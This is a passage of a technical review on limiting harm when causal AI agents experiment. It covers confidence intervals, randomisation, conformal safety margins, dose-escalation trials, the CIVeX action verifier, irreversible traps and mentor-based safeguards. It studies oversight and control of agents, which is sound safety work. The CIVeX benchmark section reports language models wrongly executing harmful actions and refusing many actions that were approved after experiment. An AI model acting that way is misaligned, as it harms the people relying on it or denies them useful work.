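The causal model's uncertainty can be too small because the true graph isn't among the candidates. If the resulting bias is larger than the interval's margin, the limit is too loose in one direction and too strict in the other. Suppose people with more free time exercise more and are happier, but no candidate includes free time. An extra hour of exercise lowers mood by 0.4 points, but the influence of free time adds 0.8 to the estimated effect, so the agent's interval is 0.3 to 0.5. Its model therefore sets no limit on extra exercise, and past data allow the extra hour, so the agent can make the person's mood worse. The agent is also too strict about reducing exercise, which would have improved the person's mood. The errors are reversed if the hidden cause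 makes exercise look worse than it is, for example because the person goes running on bad days.

Even a correct model can become outdated. Suppose 400 days of randomised experiments have put the effect of exercise at 0.4 ± 0.1, and then a knee injury changes it to −0.6. After 40 more days of experiments, the average over all the records is still 0.31, so the agent doesn't limit exercise. If the margin stays at ±0.1, the lower end takes 600 days from the injury to reach −0.3, where the agent begins to rule out an extra hour. Outdated records can also make the limit too strict, if the effect becomes less harmful. An agent that used only the latest 60 days of records would begin to rule out the extra hour 27 days after the injury. But its margin would be ±0.26, so even without an injury it could reduce exercise by only 27 minutes instead of 36.

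Effects may also depart from a straight line outside the range of past data. Suppose extra exercise initially raises mood by 0.4 points per hour, but this rate falls by 0.4 with each extra hour. An extra half hour then raises mood by 0.15 points, close to the 0.2 that a straight line predicts. Three extra hours lower mood by 0.6 points, whereas the straight line predicts a gain of 1.2. By the earlier calculation, an agent confined to half-hour steps would need about 6,400 days to detect this curvature. If it used the straight line to go beyond past data, its limit would be far too loose. The limit would be too strict if the effect curved the other way, as when exercise is unpleasant at first and enjoyable later. SafeOpt at least widens its intervals away from the data, but the amount is right only if its norm bound is correct.

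The agent's own actions can change the system as well. Suppose extra exercise is pleasant for up to three weeks in a row and exhausting after that. An agent that tosses a coin each day to decide whether to recommend it will almost never observe the exhaustion, since the chance of getting heads on 21 given days in a row is about one in two million. The experiment correctly shows that occasional extra exercise helps. If the agent then recommends extra exercise every day, it creates a situation it has never tested, and its limit is too loose. If the person's body instead adapts to daily exercise, the limit is too strict. If people rate their mood higher because an app gave the advice, the limit on that advice is also too loose.

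Gradu and colleagues note that their correction works for experimental data if the records are independent of each other. An agent that learns as it goes, such as Reiser's, produces records that aren't independent, so the corrected interval can still be too narrow at either end.

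## Starting, monitoring and widening the experiments in a deployed system

An agent whose intervals may be too narrow needs to find out while its experiments are still small. Its own coin tosses let it do so, because a comparison between randomly assigned values doesn't depend on the causal graph. A cautious agent could proceed as follows:

1. It records the outcome under the person's usual routine for a few weeks.
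2. It computes the permitted range and picks one value slightly above the usual one and one slightly below.
3. Each day a random number generator picks one of the two values, and the agent stores the assignment and its probability.
4. On fixed dates, the agent compares the average outcomes of the days assigned to each value and computes an interval for the effect.
5. If the interval allows a larger step within the harm limit, the agent widens the range. If the interval allows only smaller steps, it narrows the range. If severe losses occur more often than the deployer accepts, it goes back to the usual routine.

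### Why the comparison survives a wrong graph

A fair coin balances all other influences over time, so the difference in average mood estimates the effect of the assignment even if every arrow in the agent's causal model points the wrong way.

This works only if the agent groups the days by the value it assigned, regardless of what the person then did. Suppose exercise has no effect, and mood is 6 on good days and 4 on bad days, which are equally common. On heads the agent asks for extra exercise, and the person complies only on good days. If the agent groups the days by assignment, heads days and tails days both average 5, which correctly shows no effect. If it groups them by what the person did, the days with extra exercise average 6 and the others 4.67, so exercise appears to add 1.33 points.

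Grouping results by assigned advice measures the effect of the advice rather than the exercise itself. If the person follows the advice half the time, harmful exercise looks half as harmful as it is, and the expected loss doubles if they later start following it every day. Before widening the range, an agent should therefore track how often the person follows its advice.

The agent also has to account for changes in the probability of assigning an action. Suppose it assigns extra exercise on 50 of 100 winter days, when mood averages 5, and on 90 of 100 spring days, when mood averages 6. Even if exercise has no effect, mood averages 5.64 on the extra-exercise days and 5.17 on the others. Comparing days within each season removes this false gain.

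Carry-over from one day to the next can still mislead the agent when it randomises. If a workout adds 0.4 points today and takes away 0.6 tomorrow, a comparison by today's assignment shows a gain of 0.4, although daily workouts would leave each day 0.2 points lower. To look for a delayed effect, the agent can also compare days by the previous day's assignment, or toss the coin once a week, but it must first suspect that there is one. The comparison is also reliable only if the effect stays the same over time and the person is equally likely to fill in the diary after either assignment.

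### Checking again and again

An agent that widens its range as results arrive has to check them repeatedly, and each check is another chance to be misled. If exercise has no effect and the agent computes an ordinary 95% interval after each of ten equal batches of data, the chance that at least one interval excludes zero is about 19%. With 50 batches it is about 32%, and if the agent never stops checking, an interval will eventually exclude zero.

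The agent therefore needs intervals that are valid at every check at once. It can get them by allowing a 3% chance of error at the first check, 3%/4 at the second, 3%/9 at the third and so on. These chances never add up to more than about 4.9%, however many checks there are. *Balancing Risk and Reward* (Li, Mao and Bojinov, 2023) suggests nearly the same division for software releases with no fixed number of stages. The intervals are wider than ordinary ones, by a factor of about 1.8 at the tenth check and 2.4 at the hundredth, so checking less often keeps them somewhat narrower.

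The next table applies this to the earlier exercise example. The expected loss is limited to 0.3 points, and the day-to-day noise is one point. The variables in the diary may have hidden common causes, so the agent starts from an expert's assurance that an hour of exercise changes expected mood by at most two points. It checks every 100 days and gets an estimate of 0.4 each time.

| Days of experiments | Interval for an hour of exercise | May add | May remove |
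|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 to 2 | 9 minutes | 9 minutes |
| 100 | −1.05 to 1.85 | 17 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 200 | −0.59 to 1.39 | 30 minutes | 13 minutes |
| 300 | −0.25 to 1.05 | 60 minutes (past data) | 17 minutes |
| 400 | 0.00 to 0.80 | 60 minutes (past data) | 23 minutes |

More than a year of daily experiments is a lot to ask of one person. A trustworthy list of candidate graphs would save most of that time. If the agent had to consider only the confounder and mediator graphs, it could from the start add 30 minutes or remove 36, and it would learn more in 100 days than the agent in the table learns in 300. But if the true graph isn't on the list, those first changes may already be too large.

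All the intervals should hold at once, so the true effect should lie where they all overlap. If two don't overlap, the effect has probably changed, perhaps because of an injury. The agent should then go back to the usual routine and start again with small steps.

### Adjusting the margin after each violation

The intervals in the table assume a straight-line effect and a known amount of noise. *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (Zhang, Park and Simeone, 2023) makes no assumption about the shape of the effect. It uses online conformal prediction, which widens a model's intervals after errors and narrows them after successes. The paper applies this to SafeOpt, which extends a safe set step by step using a margin that depends on a constant β.

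Their agent keeps a counter c, which starts at some value c₁ below 1. After each trial it computes

c_new = c + η · (e − a),

where e is 1 if the trial broke the safety threshold and 0 otherwise, η is an update rate, and a is the allowance per trial. For a run of T trials in which a share α may be violations, the allowance is

a = (αT − 1 − (1 − c₁)/η) / (T − 1).

The next margin is β = Φ⁻¹((c + 1)/2), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. If c is negative, it is replaced by zero. Once c reaches 1, β is infinite, and the agent may use only the values it knew to be safe at the start.

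With 100 trials, a 10% target, η = 2 and a counter that starts at zero, the allowance is about 0.086. A violation on the first trial raises the counter to 1.83. The agent then uses only known safe values for five trials, and its margin returns to zero after eleven trials without a violation.

The guarantee follows from the counter's value at the last violation, which must have been below 1 because otherwise the agent would have chosen a known safe value. There were therefore at most (1 − c₁)/η + a(T − 1) earlier violations, which is 9 in the example. Including the last one, the maximum is 10, which is exactly αT. The guarantee holds for any effect, however jagged, as long as the starting values are always safe and the agent sees every violation without noise.

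In a simulation with a target violation rate of 30% and a kernel that didn't match the true function, SafeOpt's violation rate was above the target for much of the run, while the new method's stayed below it throughout. When SafeOpt's assumptions held, it made no violations. In a test on film ratings, where a rating below 4 counted as unsafe, SafeOpt recommended some unsafe films despite its target of zero, and the new method met each of its targets.

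A limit on the violation rate still permits individual violations, and they can come early. When the counter is at zero, β is also zero, so the agent accepts any value whose best estimate is above the threshold, with no margin. With η = 0.2 instead of 2, each violation adds only about 0.19 to the counter, and the first six trials could all be violations. A designer who wants to protect people at the start should choose a large η and start the counter near 1 (at 0.95, for example, β is 1.96), but neither choice limits how bad a violation can be.

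Noise makes the method far more cautious. Zhang and colleagues also describe a version that counts an observation as a violation unless it exceeds the threshold by a margin. With 100 trials, one point of noise and 90% reliability, that margin is about 3.1 points. If the person's expected mood is normally 0.3 points above the threshold, almost every ordinary day counts as a violation, and the agent soon stops experimenting.

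### Estimating the baseline the person didn't follow

A fixed threshold also ignores how the day would have gone without the agent. Avery, da Silva and Jensen (2026), in *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies*, compare each outcome with an estimate of what standard care would have produced. They train a predictor on part of the records from standard care and measure its errors on the rest. Adding a high percentile of those errors to today's prediction gives U, an upper bound that the baseline outcome exceeds with probability at most ε. An action counts as a violation if

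outcome < U − ω,

where ω is the tolerated loss. These violations feed Zhang and colleagues' counter, while days on standard care never count as violations. Because U is sometimes too low, the agent aims for a stricter rate, (α − ε)/(1 − ε). For a 5% limit and ε = 1%, that is about 4%.

The guarantee holds only if the old records are representative of the new cases, after reweighting if necessary. The theorem gives a probability for each action, but the online part of its proof bounds the share of violations over a whole run, so it is safer to interpret the guarantee as a limit on that share.

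Avery and colleagues tested the method on a chemical-reaction simulator, film ratings and synthetic functions, each with a 10% limit on violations and ten random seeds. The violations it flagged stayed below the limit, and only a few of them were real. Optimisation without a safety constraint far exceeded the limit. The guarantee failed when the population changed and the agent ignored the change. For gradual change, Avery and colleagues have the agent return to standard care at every other step. This keeps its records current and halves the number of experiments.

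For a mood diary with one point of noise and ε = 1%, the upper bound U would be very high, about 2.3 points above the predicted mood. If ω is 0.3, a harmless action counts as a violation on 98% of days. For it to pass on 90% of days, ω would have to be about 3.6 points. Avery and colleagues acknowledge that wide bounds can make the agent return to standard care too often, and warn that controlling the violation rate isn't enough for most high-risk uses.

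Prinster and colleagues' method also calibrates on data from a safe policy, and it controls the risk from the first action onward. Their guarantee holds for finite samples and any bounded loss, even one that doesn't rise steadily as the policy becomes bolder.

### How cancer trials raise the dose

Doctors have long had to widen a range of experiments while people bear the risk. In the first trials of a cancer drug, they look for the maximum tolerated dose, at which a chosen share of patients, often a fifth to a third, suffer a dose-limiting toxicity (a medically unacceptable side effect). *Dose Finding with Escalation with Overdose Control (EWOC) in Cancer Clinical Trials* (Tighiouart and Rogatko, 2010) describes a rule for choosing each dose. After each result, the statisticians update a probability distribution for the maximum tolerated dose. The next patient gets the dose whose probability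 of exceeding that maximum equals a fixed limit.

In a 1999 trial of the drug R115777, clinicians set the lowest dose at 60 mg/m² and the highest at 600. The limit on each patient's probability of overdose rose from 0.3 to 0.5 as results came in. At 0.3, the dosing rule counts an overdose as 2.3 times as bad as an underdose of the same size. After 33 patients, the recommended dose was 328 mg/m², but the 95% interval for the maximum tolerated dose was still about 160 to 536 mg/m².

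*Adding flexibility to clinical trial designs* reports a similar rule in use.

This 2020 guide describes a trial of the lung-cancer drug ceritinib. Each new patient got the largest dose for which the estimated probability that the risk of toxicity exceeded 33% was less than 25%.

The rule limits the probability of an overdose but not the size of a step. In the R115777 trial, the statisticians initially considered every maximum tolerated dose between 60 and 600 mg/m² equally likely. If the first patient tolerated 60 mg/m², that belief would not change, so the basic formula would give the second patient 222 mg/m², nearly four times as much. A designer who distrusts the starting belief should therefore limit the size of each step as well. The rule also never raises the dose straight after a toxic reaction, and an experimenting agent should copy this property.

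In a later trial, of the drug ABR-217620, the dosing model omitted an important variable, the type of cancer. The target rate of dose-limiting toxicity was 20%, but the rate was 36% among the 11 patients with kidney cancer, while the other 28 patients got doses that were too low. The overall rate looked safe, at 15% (6 of 39 patients), because it combined the two groups. Tighiouart and Rogatko conclude that later doses should depend on cancer type. More patients would have narrowed the model's interval without revealing the problem, because the model gave a single estimate for both groups.

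### Loss budgets and limits on frequency

Technology companies often release an update to a small random share of users and then raise the share in stages. Li, Mao and Bojinov give an algorithm for choosing the share at each stage under a loss budget. Before the release, the experimenters set the largest total loss they will accept and the highest probability they will accept of exceeding it. At each stage, the algorithm gives the update to as many users as it can, up to half, while keeping the estimated risk of exceeding the budget within that stage's portion of the total risk. If a 5% risk is divided equally over ten stages, each stage is allowed about 0.5%.

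In 5,000 simulated releases with a 5% tolerance, the algorithm exceeded the budget in about 1.2% of runs, even when the outcomes didn't follow a bell curve. It failed when the update became more harmful at every stage, because it predicted each stage from the earlier ones. An agent that widens its range faces the same danger if larger doses do disproportionately more harm.

They also reconstructed a six-stage release at LinkedIn from group statistics. The company's data scientists had chosen the schedule without a stated budget, but it roughly matched what the algorithm would have chosen with a budget of 1,500 and a tighter limit in the early stages. So people who release software cautiously may be applying an unwritten harm limit.

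The budget covers the net effect on all users who get the update, so some users' gains can offset other users' losses.

Micro-randomised trials are closer to the mood app. In these studies, a health app randomises whether to send each user a prompt, often several times a day. When the app adapts to the user, researchers usually set a minimum and a maximum probability of sending one. The minimum keeps the comparison informative, unlike Reiser's ever-shrinking ε. The maximum limits the burden on the user, but neither bound limits the harm a single prompt can do.

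| Practice | Who sets the limit | What it limits |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer dose trial | Clinicians and trial statisticians | Probability of giving a patient too high a dose |
| Phased software release | The company's experimenters | Net loss over all users who get the update |
| Micro-randomised trial | The researchers | How often the app intervenes |

### When the causal model is implicit

Language-model agents that act through software tools have no explicit list of candidate graphs from which to compute a permitted range, but they may have learned something equivalent. In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) consider an agent that makes one decision in an environment governed by a causal graph. They prove that if the agent's regret stays below a small bound δ under a large set of changes to the environment, an observer can reconstruct an approximate causal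 model from its decisions alone. The model's error grows in proportion to δ when δ is small, and if the agent is optimal, the observer can recover the model exactly. The result holds for almost all environments, and the exceptions require finely tuned probabilities.

The proof works by mixing two interventions and observing when the agent changes its prediction. Suppose the agent earns one point for correctly predicting whether Y will be 1 or 0, and an observer wants to know P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)). The observer tells the agent that someone will set X = 1 with probability q and otherwise set Y = 0. An optimal agent predicts Y = 1 only if q times the unknown probability exceeds one half. If it switches at q = 0.625, the unknown probability is 0.5 / 0.625 = 0.8. An agent with a regret of up to 0.1 could switch anywhere between 0.56 and 0.69, so the observer's estimate could fall anywhere between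 about 0.73 and 0.89.

The reconstruction doesn't reveal how uncertain the agent is. An agent that estimates 0.8 from ten observations makes the same predictions here as one that estimates 0.8 from ten thousand. A harm limit would apply very differently to the two, because the first agent's interval is much wider. The reconstruction also requires the agent's decisions under a great many interventions, and a deployer usually sees only a few.

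The theorem assumes that the agent's decision doesn't affect the environment, so it leaves out the case that matters most for experiments. It covers a forecast of tomorrow's mood but not advice to exercise, which could affect that mood. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to such decisions but don't prove it. For now, a deployer who wants to limit a language-model agent's experiments needs a separate program to compute the range. That program should also make the random choices, because a language model's "random" choice may depend on the conversation, including what the user has just said about their mood.

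### CIVeX, a separate check on actions

Rovai's CIVeX is a program of this kind. It takes an action that a language-model agent proposes, together with past data and a causal graph that the designer has committed to, and returns one of four verdicts:

- **Execute:** the graph and data suffice to estimate the effect, the 95% lower bound on the benefit is high enough, and the action's cost is within a limit.
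- **Reject:** the effect can be estimated, but the action fails one of those two tests.
- **Experiment:** a hidden common cause prevents an estimate, but the action is cheap and reversible.
- **Abstain:** the effect can't be estimated, and the action is too costly or irreversible to try.

For example, an agent proposes adding an index to a database. The graph includes two measured confounders. After adjusting for them, CIVeX estimates a saving of 3.10 milliseconds, with a lower bound of 2.85, and approves the action. If the graph also had a hidden cause of both the decision and the speed, CIVeX would request an experiment.

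Rovai built the benchmark as well as the program. It has 1,890 simulated decisions in six families, such as restarting a service or deleting old logs, and about half the actions are harmful. In 840 of the decisions, a strong hidden confounder makes harmful actions look helpful in the logs and helpful ones look harmful. A false execution means carrying out a harmful action. The score rewards useful actions and correct refusals, and penalises harm and missed opportunities.

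| Verifier | False executions, moderate confounding | Score | False executions, strong confounding | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect knowledge | 0% | 2.90 | 0% | 2.76 |
| CIVeX | 0% | 2.29 | 0% | 2.23 |
| CIVeX without experiments | 0% | 2.04 | 0% | 0.99 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, with reasoning | 0.2% | 2.28 | 0% | 1.65 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, with reasoning | 2.3% | 2.08 | 1.0% | 1.82 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, one-word answer | 5.7% | 1.87 | 10.2% | 1.57 |
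| Refuse everything | 0% | 1.43 | 0% | 0.99 |

The language models received the same graph and a summary of the same data. Reasoning step by step made Opus much safer, but under strong confounding it refused many actions that CIVeX approved after an experiment. Newer models have since replaced both language models, so the table is weak evidence about what current models can do. But even a current model applies the lower bound only when it reasons correctly, whereas CIVeX applies it every time.

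Under strong confounding, CIVeX without experiments scores no better than refusing everything, so its whole advantage there comes from the experiments. The benchmark makes these experiments unrealistically easy. When CIVeX requests one, the simulator supplies data from an ideal randomised trial, and the score counts only the final decision, so harm during the trial doesn't affect it. CIVeX also doesn't choose the size of the experiment. A permitted range could set the size, at least for actions that come in degrees.

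Rovai proves that the probability of executing a harmful action is at most 5% per proposal, given a correct graph and valid intervals. The share of harmful actions among those executed can be higher, because the limit is per proposal and not per executed action.

To test how much CIVeX depends on the graph, Rovai relabelled some measured confounders as hidden. CIVeX still made no false executions, but the share of decisions in which it correctly approved an action fell from 32.4% to 17.9%. This kind of error only makes the program more cautious. The dangerous error is leaving a real hidden confounder out of the graph, as in the earlier example of free time, because CIVeX could then approve a harmful action without first requiring an experiment.

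## Irreversible harm

CIVeX, the action checker described above, requests an experiment only when the action is low-stakes and reversible. Most of the other methods let the agent learn from small mistakes and average the harm over the days that follow. Suppose a bad recommendation lowers someone's mood by two points for three days. The total loss of six points averages 0.06 points a day over 100 days and 0.006 over 1,000. If the person never recovers, the average loss stays near two points a day, however long the agent runs and whatever it learns from the mistake.

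A trap is a set of states that the agent can't leave once it has entered. A tendon injury that never fully heals puts a person in one, because no later recommendation can return them to how they were before the injury.

### Two unknown actions

Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, gives a simple example. An agent must choose between A and B, and its first choice is final. In one possible world, A earns one point a day forever and B earns nothing. In the other world the rewards are the other way round. The agent has no data yet, so it has to use the same rule in both worlds. Its regret after T days is:

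| Rule | A is good, B is a trap | B is good, A is a trap |
|---|---|---|
| Choose A | 0 | T |
| Choose B | T | 0 |
| Toss a fair coin | T/2 on average | T/2 on average |

Under any rule, regret grows in proportion to time in at least one of the worlds. The agent can still avoid harm if it has a third option that it knows to be safe. For example, if leaving things alone is safe and earns half a point a day, an agent that always leaves things alone has a regret of T/2 after T days in both worlds but harms nobody.

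*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) explains that most regret guarantees avoid this problem by assuming either that there are no traps or that the agent starts afresh after each episode. Algorithms that guarantee low regret under these assumptions, in a broad enough range of environments, eventually enter every trap they encounter.

### An agent that has to try everything

Asymptotic optimality is a weaker requirement than low regret. An agent is asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment, its expected future reward converges to that of the best possible policy. An environment is computable if a computer program could calculate its probabilities. The comparison starts from the agent's current position, so an agent stuck in a trap counts as optimal once it does as well as possible inside the trap.

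Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove that asymptotic optimality is too strong a requirement for an agent in a dangerous world. They assume that no course of action in the true environment leads to nearly maximal reward forever. Then, with probability 1, any given event either happens or becomes inaccessible to an asymptotically optimal agent, meaning that the agent eventually stops getting recognisable opportunities to cause the event with at least some fixed probability. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or incapacitated.

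The proof runs roughly as follows:

1. Suppose the agent tries some risky behaviour n times and then never again, although it keeps getting the chance.
2. Imagine a second world that matches the true one so far, but in which attempt n + 1 brings maximal reward forever. This world is also computable, and the agent's data can't rule it out.
3. In the second world, the agent forgoes that reward at every opportunity, so it isn't asymptotically optimal there.
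4. An asymptotically optimal agent must therefore try the behaviour infinitely often.
5. If each attempt destroys the agent with probability at least ε, its chance of surviving n separate attempts is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 1%, that is 37% after 100 attempts and 0.004% after 1,000.

*A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) describes a theoretical agent of this kind, Inq, which explores more when it expects to learn more about its environment. Its probability of exploring falls towards zero, but it never stops exploring permanently.

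The theorem puts no limit on how long the agent can take to enter a trap. An agent that experiments with probability 1/t on day t also never stops experimenting, but it runs only about ten experiments on average in its first 10,000 days. If each has a 1% chance of ending in a trap, the agent has about a 9% chance of having entered one by then.

An agent that maximises expected reward under its own beliefs may stop exploring. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, action A always pays 0.5, while action B pays nothing until some unknown day and 1 from then on. The agent initially believes there is a 50% chance that B will never pay and a 25% chance that it pays from the start. Each day counts for 90% as much as the day before. Trying B once at the start is worth

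0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.5875,

which beats the 0.5 from A. But if the agent tries B on day 100 and gets nothing, the chance that B will never pay rises to 102/103. Another attempt is then worth at most

(102/103) × 0.9 × 0.5 + (1/103) × 1 = 0.455,

so the agent sticks with A. If B starts paying on day 5,000, the agent will never find out. Cohen and colleagues consider this reasonable behaviour, given the dangers of exploring forever. It doesn't make the agent safe, however, because the agent tried B at the very start. Had B been a trap that its beliefs left out, one attempt would have been enough.

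The theorem applies only to asymptotically optimal agents. An agent with a harm limit isn't asymptotically optimal, because it may permanently refuse to try values outside its permitted range. Reiser's agent isn't either, because a few unlucky results can make it permanently abandon a useful variable. Both agents can still enter a trap by mistake.

### A threshold that no candidate graph contains

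A causal agent is more likely to enter a trap, a state it cannot recover from, because of a confident but wrong forecast than because it was exploring. If something fails just outside the range of conditions in the agent's records, its linear models will all predict that the trend continues, whatever causal directions they assume.

Suppose a person runs for two hours on half of all days and rests on the others. The mean is one hour and the standard deviation is also one hour, so Reiser's formula for the highest value gives

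1 + 1.645 × 1 = 2.645 hours,

nearly 40 minutes longer than any run in the diary. Suppose also that every candidate graph puts the effect of running between 0.3 and 0.5 points of mood per hour. All of them then forecast that the longest run will beat a two-hour run by 0.2 to 0.3 points. The pessimistic rule permits the run because no model predicts a loss. But at 2.5 hours a tendon tears, and the person's mood is two points lower from then on.

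More records of ordinary days wouldn't help, because they would narrow the interval around 0.4 and make the agent more confident. Smaller steps wouldn't help either, because runs of 2.1, 2.2 and 2.3 hours would each make the person slightly happier, and each result would support going further. Experiments can even remove a limit that protected the person by luck. In the earlier stress example, ruling out the mediator graph removed the model's limit on extra exercise, although the agent had learned nothing about tendons.

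Even if the model included the threshold, a badly written limit could still allow the experiment. If the agent put the chance of a tear at 10%, the expected loss on the day would be 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 points, which is within the limit of 0.3 used earlier. But the loss from a tear would recur every day, so the expected loss over 1,000 days would be 200 points. For irreversible harm, the limit therefore has to count future losses as well.

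### Experimenting only where the person can go back

The most direct response is to permit only experiments that can be undone. Murali and colleagues' rover does this by entering a location only if it can return. The deployer of a mood app might allow the agent to randomise reminder times but not to experiment with medication. However, the agent then never learns about the excluded actions, some of which may be the most useful.

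However, the agent has to predict reversibility too. The diary shows that the person recovered from every two-hour run, so a model fitted to it would probably classify a 2.6-hour run as reversible. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) mentions a method by Grinsztajn and others that infers reversibility from the order of events. If one state always comes before another, the method classifies the change from the first to the second as irreversible. The method has no formal regret guarantee, and it can't learn that a torn tendon is irreversible from a diary that doesn't record one.

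The best reply is that it is easier to predict from other people's experience whether harm can be reversed than how an action will affect one person's mood. A physiotherapist knows that tendons heal slowly without knowing how much this person enjoys running. The agent can also treat every unfamiliar action as irreversible until someone shows otherwise, so that most errors lead to missed opportunities rather than injuries. Waiting for mood and soreness to return to normal before each longer run would help prevent gradual damage, but not a sudden tear.

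### Asking a mentor

Another response is to let the agent hand difficult decisions to a mentor, who may be a person or a trusted program that knows how to act safely. Kosoy's agent keeps a finite list of hypotheses, each describing both the environment and the mentor's behaviour. It takes an action itself only if the mentor would sometimes take that action under every hypothesis the agent still considers. Otherwise it delegates to the mentor. This is similar to the worst-case rule over candidate graphs, but here an action counts as safe if the mentor would sometimes take it.

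The guarantee requires a mentor who never enters a trap and who picks the best action with at least some minimum probability. If the agent plans 16 times further ahead, the bound on its total regret grows about eightfold and the number of delegations roughly doubles. Kosoy's proof covers only finite sets of states, actions and hypotheses.

Cohen and colleagues drop that restriction with an agent called Mentee, which leaves all exploration to its mentor. They prove that Mentee eventually performs at least as well as the mentor, and that its probability of asking for help falls to zero. They also tested Mentee in a simulated grid where a fifth of the squares held traps. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Mentee asked for help on about 7% of steps and earned more reward than its mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents.

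Mentee's safety guarantee covers only exploration. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that poor generalisation could still lead the agent to destruction while it exploits what it has learned. This gap is serious for an agent like Reiser's because it uses the median for exploratory draws but the extremes for exploitation.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell's agent asks the mentor for help whenever its situation is too far from those in which the mentor recommended the action it is considering. They prove that if the right action can change independently across many small ranges of situations, an agent that asks on a shrinking share of days is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even when the mentor would avoid one. But if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn, both their agent's extra risk of catastrophe over the whole run and the share of days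 on which it asks approach zero as the run gets longer.

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extend this to agents that must also earn a high reward, in environments with infinitely many states and no resets. With n variables describing the situation, the bound on the number of questions grows with time T as

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)).

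Ignoring constants, that allows about 1,000 questions in 10,000 days with one variable and about 4,600 with five. With five variables, a physiotherapist could have to answer on nearly half of all days, which would make this safeguard expensive.

Both results assume that advice for one situation is nearly as good in a similar one. A sudden threshold can violate this assumption. Plaut and colleagues discuss a 3 mm and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray. They argue that if the risk of cancer jumps at 3 mm, a good description of the two spots would treat them as dissimilar. That is true, but writing such a description requires knowing about the jump.

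The newest of these guarantees handles unknown thresholds more directly. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes an agent whose real rewards lie between 0 and 1 but which believes that a reward of −L is possible. After a long run of good rewards, it has little to gain from trying something new and could lose a lot. It hands control to a mentor whenever its reward forecast drops to −1 or below. If L is 999, a 0.2% chance of receiving −L forever is enough to trigger this. The agent also hands over control at random to learn from the mentors, with a probability that falls from 10% at step 1,000 to 1% at step one million.

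If L is large enough, the agent provably never becomes the first to trigger a simple event when it acts for itself. An event is simple if a short computer program can recognise it, and each extra bit in the program doubles the required L. "The first run longer than two hours" would be a fairly simple event, so with a large L the agent would leave the decision to take such a run to the mentor, even with no data on tendons. The agent also eventually does about as well as its best mentor on almost all steps.

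Ebtekar and Cohen list several drawbacks: no computer can run the agent exactly, harmless novelties are as hard to reach as harmful ones, and the guarantee is only as good as the mentors. If a mentor suggests a 2.6-hour run even once, that alone removes the protection.

Without a mentor, an agent can still decline to act. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) studies an agent that either abstains, which is always safe, or follows an existing policy, which can do unlimited damage. The algorithm acts only in situations fairly close to familiar ones, and only where the evidence doesn't already show harm. Its average regret shrinks to zero if situations arrive independently from a fixed distribution and the outcome changes at a bounded rate as the situation varies, which rules out sudden thresholds. Liaw and Plaut also prove that no algorithm can guarantee this if every situation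 is very unfamiliar, because there is no safe place to start learning.

### Outer limits from outside knowledge

Kosoy argues that no agent can avoid traps without prior knowledge, which people can supply either through a mentor or as a formal specification. Fixed outer limits are the simplest specification. The clinicians in the cancer trials set a maximum dose before treating anyone, and the deployer of a mood app can likewise set a maximum amount of running. The agent may then use only values within both the permitted range and the outer limits.

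In the running example, a cap of two hours would prevent the injury. If the cap were unnecessary, it would lower mood by about 0.26 points on each day that the agent would have recommended the longer run. Without the cap, a tear would lower mood by two points on every later day. If the agent would have recommended that run daily, the cap improves expected mood once the chance of such a threshold exceeds about 11%. A deployer who cares more about harm than about missed gains would keep the cap even if that chance were much lower.

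A daily cap doesn't prevent harm that builds up over time. Two hours every day would stay within the cap but double this person's usual weekly total. The deployer therefore also needs limits on totals and combinations, and has to think of them before the first injury.
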